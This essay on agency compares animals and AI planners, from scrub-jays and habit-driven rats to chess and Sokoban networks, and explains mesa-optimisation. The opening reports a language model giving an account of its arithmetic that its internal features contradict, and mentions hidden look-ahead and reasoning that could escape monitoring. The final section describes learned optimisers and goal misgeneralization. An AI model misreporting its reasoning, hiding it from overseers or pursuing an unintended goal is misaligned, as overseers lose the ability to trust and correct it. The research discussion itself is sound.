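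The text may also misdescribe the process. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Its features had instead estimated the rough size of the sum and computed the last digit along separate paths. That explanation came after the sum, but reasoning written before an answer also needs checking, which researchers can do by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

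Training can also teach a model to look ahead in its internal states instead of in written text. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model feed its internal states back into itself for several steps before choosing a token, and trained those states to predict upcoming tokens. Later steps could revise earlier ones before the model wrote anything. In a small Sudoku, for instance, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row allows only 3, so the first must be 1. On full-sized Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.5%, while giving the model extra blank tokens to process brought no gain. This shows that a language model can learn hidden look-ahead when trained to do so, but not that ordinary models have it.

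The rhyme experiments provide little evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable than the models tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems, without writing out its working, that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Those scores measure what the model can solve, and finding out whether it plans the solutions would require experiments on its internal activity.

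## Do decoupled representation and planning mark a threshold of agency?

Philosophers and biologists disagree about what makes a system an agent, so finding that a language model forms plans internally, evaluates them and acts on the result would not settle whether it is one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal". A thermostat arguably has that capacity, so most accounts require something more.

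According to the threshold claim, decoupled representation and planning are what the thermostat lacks. The claim could mean that this capacity is necessary for agency, that it is sufficient, or only that it marks one grade of agency among several. On the last reading, simpler creatures might be agents too, but they could not choose an action for its expected effects. Any of these claims could also be about decoupling alone, since a jay may have flexible memories without planning.

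*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends a strong version of the claim that agency requires decoupled representation. It holds that an agent's essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take a demanding case, human intentional action, as their model, which makes simpler forms of agency difficult to explain.

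### Beliefs, desires and inner trials

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed an experimental test in 1990 for whether an animal's action is intentional. On their account, an action is intentional only if it results from a belief that the action will bring about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters change the relationship between action and outcome, for example by withholding food whenever the animal performs the action. An animal that acts on such a belief should then stop.

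Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail this test. Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl moved away when a chick ran towards it and came closer when the chick backed away. The chicks kept running at the bowl. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have sustained a belief that approaching worked.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When the experimenters withheld the food each time the bird pecked, the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food without pecking should have weakened any belief that pecking was useful, but it revived the pecking.

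Heyes and Dickinson would not accept a decoupled representation as sufficient for intentional action. They ask how anyone could know that a bee's "cognitive map" has intentional properties unless the map can control behaviour that is rational given what it represents. Evolution can make a mechanical response look rational in natural conditions, so they want tests under different conditions.

However, they do not require planning. A rat can pass both tests by connecting one action with one outcome, without comparing alternatives. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can capture this kind of belief-desire psychology. For example, the thought of a goal may call to mind the action that previously achieved it.

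Daniel Dennett's classification in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) is more directly about planning. He ranks creatures by how they discover which actions are good. Darwinian creatures have inborn responses, and those with bad ones die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out responses and repeat the ones that bring rewards, which works only if an early mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures test actions internally before trying them, so that, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, their hypotheses can die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from their culture, especially words.

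Dennett sets a low standard for Popperian creatures, and mammals, birds, reptiles and fish all meet it because they can use information to sort their options before acting. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he adds that the inner test can rely on the body's reactions, since feeling sick or afraid at the thought of an action is a fairly reliable sign that the action is a bad idea. By this standard, the negative values that spread back from walls in the Sokoban network could count as an inner test.

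In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency in the human line: goal-directed agency in early vertebrates, intentional agency in the first mammals, rational agency in the first apes and shared agency in early humans. An emptywheel blog post about the book, *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, explains the step from the first type to the second. A hunting lizard makes a series of go or no-go decisions, while a squirrel that spots a nut on a lower branch looks at the nut, the trunk and the nut again before it jumps or climbs down. Tomasello infers that the squirrel is considering both options, using an "executive tier" that simulates possible actions and their probable outcomes.

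Looking back and forth is weak evidence of simulation, since jumping spiders also scan the available walkways and may simply be following an unbroken line. But the distinction itself is close to the one between cued and detached representation. In his later book *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello applies it to children, who represent only actualities at birth and begin to represent possibilities at 9 to 12 months.

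These accounts mostly support the claim about grades. Heyes and Dickinson distinguish intentional action from other behaviour, and Tomasello already counts lizards as agents. Dennett classifies ways of finding good actions and does not make inner testing a condition for having goals.

### Agency without planning

Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that agency began before belief, desire or even perception. In his view, an organism acts when the whole organism produces coordinated behaviour that serves its needs. He suggests that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it swims by beating its cilia. A heartbeat does not count, because only a part of the organism produces it. One difficulty is saying what observation would show that a movement came from the whole organism and not from several parts that happen to work together.

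Some biologists apply the term even more broadly. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) claim that there is no life without agency. They regard a cell's self-maintenance as agency, for example when it adds unsaturated fats to its outer membrane if the membrane stiffens, or saturated fats if it becomes too fluid. They also propose higher levels of agency, up to the ability to follow preconceived goals, which they associate especially with humans.

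The disagreement is partly about what "agency" means. Rosslenbroich and colleagues define it to include internal processes such as metabolism, whereas Heyes and Dickinson want to know why an animal chose an action. A plant could be an agent in the first sense without contradicting the claim that planning marks a higher grade of agency.

Patrick Butlin's account challenges necessity more seriously because it concerns choice. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which requires a system to learn to produce an output when an internal state indicates something about the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, since it outputs "panda" when its internal activity indicates a picture of a panda. Butlin thinks AlexNet is obviously not an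 agent.

He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system's outputs must affect its later inputs, and it must learn to favour outputs because they lead to better results over a whole episode. AlexNet fails this test because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also fails, because its choices don't change the situation it faces.

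But Butlin's condition does not require a transition model. In Monte Carlo control, a simple form of reinforcement learning, a program plays many episodes and records the total reward that followed each action. It then favors the actions with the highest average totals. In the four-room maze, suppose entering B was followed by totals of 10, 8 and 9, and entering C by 5, 7 and 6. The averages are 9 and 6, so the program learns to enter B because doing so tends to lead to food, even though B itself holds none. It learns this without representing where the door to B leads.

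### An animal that acts from habit

A rat that presses a lever out of habit is a natural test of whether agency requires decoupled representation and planning. It keeps pressing after the food has lost its value and, according to *The three principles of action*, even if pressing now stops the food from coming. Yet its behaviour still seems to have a purpose. The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* argue that habits exist so that an animal can repeatedly bring about rewarding outcomes, and that a habitual press therefore happens in order to get food.

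This is plausible while the rat still wants the food. Once it dislikes the food, its pressing serves only an end it used to have. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley describes an intentional agent as one that can try, fail and try again by various means to the same end. A habit that links a stimulus directly to a response cannot support this, because it does not store the end separately from the means.

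The rat is not a clear counterexample to necessity, because the same rat can represent outcomes on other occasions. Someone who drives home without thinking about the route is still an agent during the drive. A creature with only habits would be a better test, but it is hard to show that any animal is like this. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that even showing that one action is a habit is not straightforward. The evidence is that behaviour fails to change, which could also happen because an experiment was too weak.

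The Monte Carlo program avoids this problem because we know it has no transition model. It still learns to reach the food, and its actions depend on what has worked over whole journeys. Someone who thinks agents must anticipate outcomes can refuse to call it an agent. But they would then need another word for what distinguishes it from a thermostat, and the disagreement would be about how to use "agent".

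### A route finder without ends of its own

A satellite navigation program is a test case for whether decoupled representation and planning are sufficient for agency. Its map carries information about distant roads and can guide any number of journeys. It has a transition model, because it stores which junction each road leads to and how long the drive takes. It also searches among routes. For a trip to the station, it might compare 18 minutes by the ring road with 25 minutes through the centre. If an accident adds 10 minutes to the ring road, the program switches to the route through the centre before the car reaches the turning.

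If the program also steers the car, it meets all three of Bush and colleagues' requirements for planning. But the passenger alone chooses its destination. A taxi driver also goes where passengers ask, but for reasons of their own, such as earning a living. The program has no such reasons, which suggests that planning is not sufficient for agency.

One could reply that the program does have the goal of minimising travel time. Dennett attributes goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict what it does, and this goal predicts the program's choices very well. On that view, the route finder has goals in a limited sense, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that decoupled representation and planning are sufficient for agency. Butlin rejects this. He holds that planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency, and here the programmers supplied the model and the program has learned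 nothing about what its outputs lead to.

### Several dimensions and no single line

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions of agency instead of a single threshold. Goal-directedness means seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbances. Autonomy means acting without outside prompting and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system ranks higher on planning the further ahead it can plan. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which in the fullest sense includes being able to reflect on them.

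One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked overall. A jay, for example, acts in the physical world without prompting, while the Sokoban agent acts only in a simulated one. But the Sokoban agent's plans can extend 50 steps ahead, and it is uncertain whether jays plan at all. If the Sokoban agent scores higher on planning, neither has more agency overall.

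Dung's account still requires an agent to have some goal-directedness, whatever its other scores. This standard is low, because Dung follows Dennett in attributing goals where they help to predict behaviour, and so attributes to a basic language model the goal of predicting text accurately. Butlin says that such a model is not an agent, because its outputs do not affect its inputs during training, so it never experiences their effects and cannot learn to exploit them.

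Dung's standard for planning is also lower than in most of the experiments on jays and networks. Any learned sensitivity to instrumental value counts as minimal planning, so a model-free learner qualifies. Dung lists scrub-jays as an example of minimal planning, but jays could meet this standard without anticipating a future need, the ability the caching experiments were meant to establish.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) recognises a higher grade of agency, arguing that systems which search forward using a model of their environment can act for reasons in a plausible sense of the phrase. Dung thinks such search shows only goal-directed control, and suggests that acting for reasons may also require a system to represent its reasons as reasons and to approve or reject them. Few animals would meet that requirement, and looking ahead in chess falls far short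 of it.

### The four cases compared

The accounts give quite different verdicts on the scrub-jay, the rat and the two game-playing networks.

| Account | Scrub-jay | Rat at a choice point | Chess network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyes and Dickinson | Good evidence of desire, less of belief | Rats pass both tests with levers | No clear way to test desire | Responds to changed consequences, but no clear test of desire |
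| Dennett | Popperian | Popperian | Tests moves inwardly | Tests routes inwardly |
| Tomasello | Probably similar to mammals | Intentional agent | Represents possibilities, but does not monitor its actions | Represents possibilities and revises plans as it acts |
| Burge | Agent | Agent | Not an organism | Not an organism |
| Butlin | Agent | Agent | Not an agent by itself | Agent |
| Dung | High autonomy and efficacy | High autonomy and efficacy | Some planning, little autonomy | Longer plans, low efficacy |

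The accounts disagree mainly about what kind of agents the animals are. The jay avoided crickets it had learned would be stale, which suggests its searches depended on the current value of the food. There is less evidence that it would stop searching if searching made the food disappear, which would be closer to the belief test. Tomasello leaves birds out of his history, but in a passage emptywheel quotes, he writes that crows, jays and parrots have "almost certainly" evolved executive control similar to that of mammals.

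Rats have passed both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests for intentional agency, but in experiments with levers. At a junction, sweeps of activity in a rat's hippocampus represent possible paths, although nobody has shown that they determine which way the rat turns. The lever experiments are therefore good evidence that rats are intentional agents, while the sweeps are much weaker evidence that a rat at a junction is planning.

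The networks are harder to classify. If researchers add a wall, the Sokoban agent often changes its route, so it responds to changes in what its actions will do. But researchers have no obvious way to remove its goal of putting boxes on targets. Moving a target changes the agent's situation rather than its goal, and changing the reward after training has no effect if the weights are fixed. The agent might therefore appear to have something like beliefs but no separate desire that researchers could test.

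Butlin's account distinguishes between two networks that both look ahead. The Sokoban agent learned from the rewards that followed its own moves, whereas the chess network learned to match the results of another program's searches. Butlin argues that a system trained to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour is not an agent, because the consequences of its outputs did not affect its learning. By this reasoning, the chess network is not an agent even though it represents later moves, while a simple Monte Carlo program that represents none is an agent.

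Whether a chess system counts as an agent also depends on what one includes in the system. Abel and colleagues argue that agency is "fundamentally frame-dependent", meaning that a system has it only relative to a frame of reference. One frame might contain only the chess network, and another the whole process in which networks guide searches and the results train later networks. That larger process is sensitive to which moves lead to winning positions, so Butlin's condition might apply to it.

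### Whose plan and whose goal

A defender of sufficiency could exclude the route finder, but not the Sokoban agent, by requiring that the system learn to plan. But two networks could have exactly the same weights even if one was trained by reward and the other was trained to copy it. On Butlin's account only the first would be an agent, yet every probe and edit would give the same result in both, so no experiment on the finished networks could show which one was the agent. It also seems wrong to exclude animals whose ability to plan is inborn. If a jumping spider were born able to compare routes, its choices would not obviously be less its own.

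Another way to exclude the route finder is to require that plans serve the system's own goals, but accounts differ over what makes a goal its own. For Butlin, learning from reward is enough, and the system remains an agent if engineers stop the learning afterwards. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that an agent's standards of success come from its need to keep itself in existence. The jay meets this condition because it will starve without food, but the Sokoban agent does not, since its network continues to exist whether or not it solves a level.

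Neither condition requires planning. A bacterium might meet the biological one, and a model-free learner meets Butlin's. If a planner becomes an agent by having goals of its own, then planning affects only how flexibly it can pursue them. This favours the view that planning marks a grade of agency rather than the threshold.

A third suggestion is that a plan must control action over time. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention limits what a person later considers, so someone who has decided to take the train stops comparing it with driving. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that coherence is a dimension of agency that accounts of AI have largely overlooked. A person at a buffet may want both food and the respect of friends. If their priorities changed from minute to minute, each action could undo the last, even if each was well calculated. Shea expects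 this danger to grow as the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex.

The chess network keeps no memory between moves, so it must plan again from each new position. The Sokoban agent stores its plan, and erasing the stored plan makes it play much worse. In this respect, the Sokoban agent has more lasting control over its actions than the chess network. However, it has only one kind of goal, which makes coherence easier.

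Offline planning is still not sufficient for agency when the system also has lasting control. *Feedback is central to agency* discusses a self-driving car that simulates possible plans, acts, and then plans again after its own movement has changed conditions on the road. A route finder connected to a car can do the same even if its passenger chooses every destination.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI researchers could learn from the series of architectures that animals evolved. The networks do not fit neatly into that series. The chess network can represent possibilities, an ability Tomasello associates with mammals and older infants, but it lacks the monitoring he attributes even to lizards.

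### Planners that training produces

Researchers connect learned planning with learned optimisation because a network that plans may be searching for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. People have optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything.

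Training is an optimiser because it adjusts a network's weights to improve a score the designers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call this score the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because training rewards good results without directly checking the network's objective.

For example, suppose that every target in the Sokoban training levels is red and nothing else is. A network whose objective is to put boxes on targets would make the same moves and earn the same rewards as one whose objective is to put boxes on red squares. Their behavior would differ only in a level with a blue target or a red square that was not a target. In such a level, the network with the red-square objective could plan well and still put boxes in the wrong places.

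Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The experiment shows that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing something other than what its designers intended.

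The Sokoban agent in the planning studies can plan, but it may not meet the strict definition of an optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues found no scores for whole plans inside it, so it is unclear whether it explicitly represents any objective. The route finder clearly does, because it adds up travel times and chooses the route with the smallest total. It therefore counts as an optimiser, even though it did not acquire its objective through training.

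Finding a planner tells researchers where to look for a goal. The Sokoban network builds paths backwards from the targets, which is good evidence that those squares are the goals of its plans. Researchers could go further by finding the signal that marks a target, adding it to an empty square, and checking whether the network brings a box there. If it did, they would know what starts planning in those levels. They would still not know whether the same signal marks the right squares in unfamiliar levels, or whether the network has any goal beyond the level it is playing.

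The same problem arises with language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* states that no established method can reliably attribute goals to such systems. It studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal, comparing its moves with the best possible ones and analysing its internal representations. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in training, and internal evidence can show which information the model uses to choose a move.

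A network could have goals even if researchers find no planner in it. The agent that ran past the coin could have done so by habit, without representing the end of the level as an outcome. Such habits could make a network persistently pursue the wrong goal, though without planning it would be less able to find a new route when something blocked its way.
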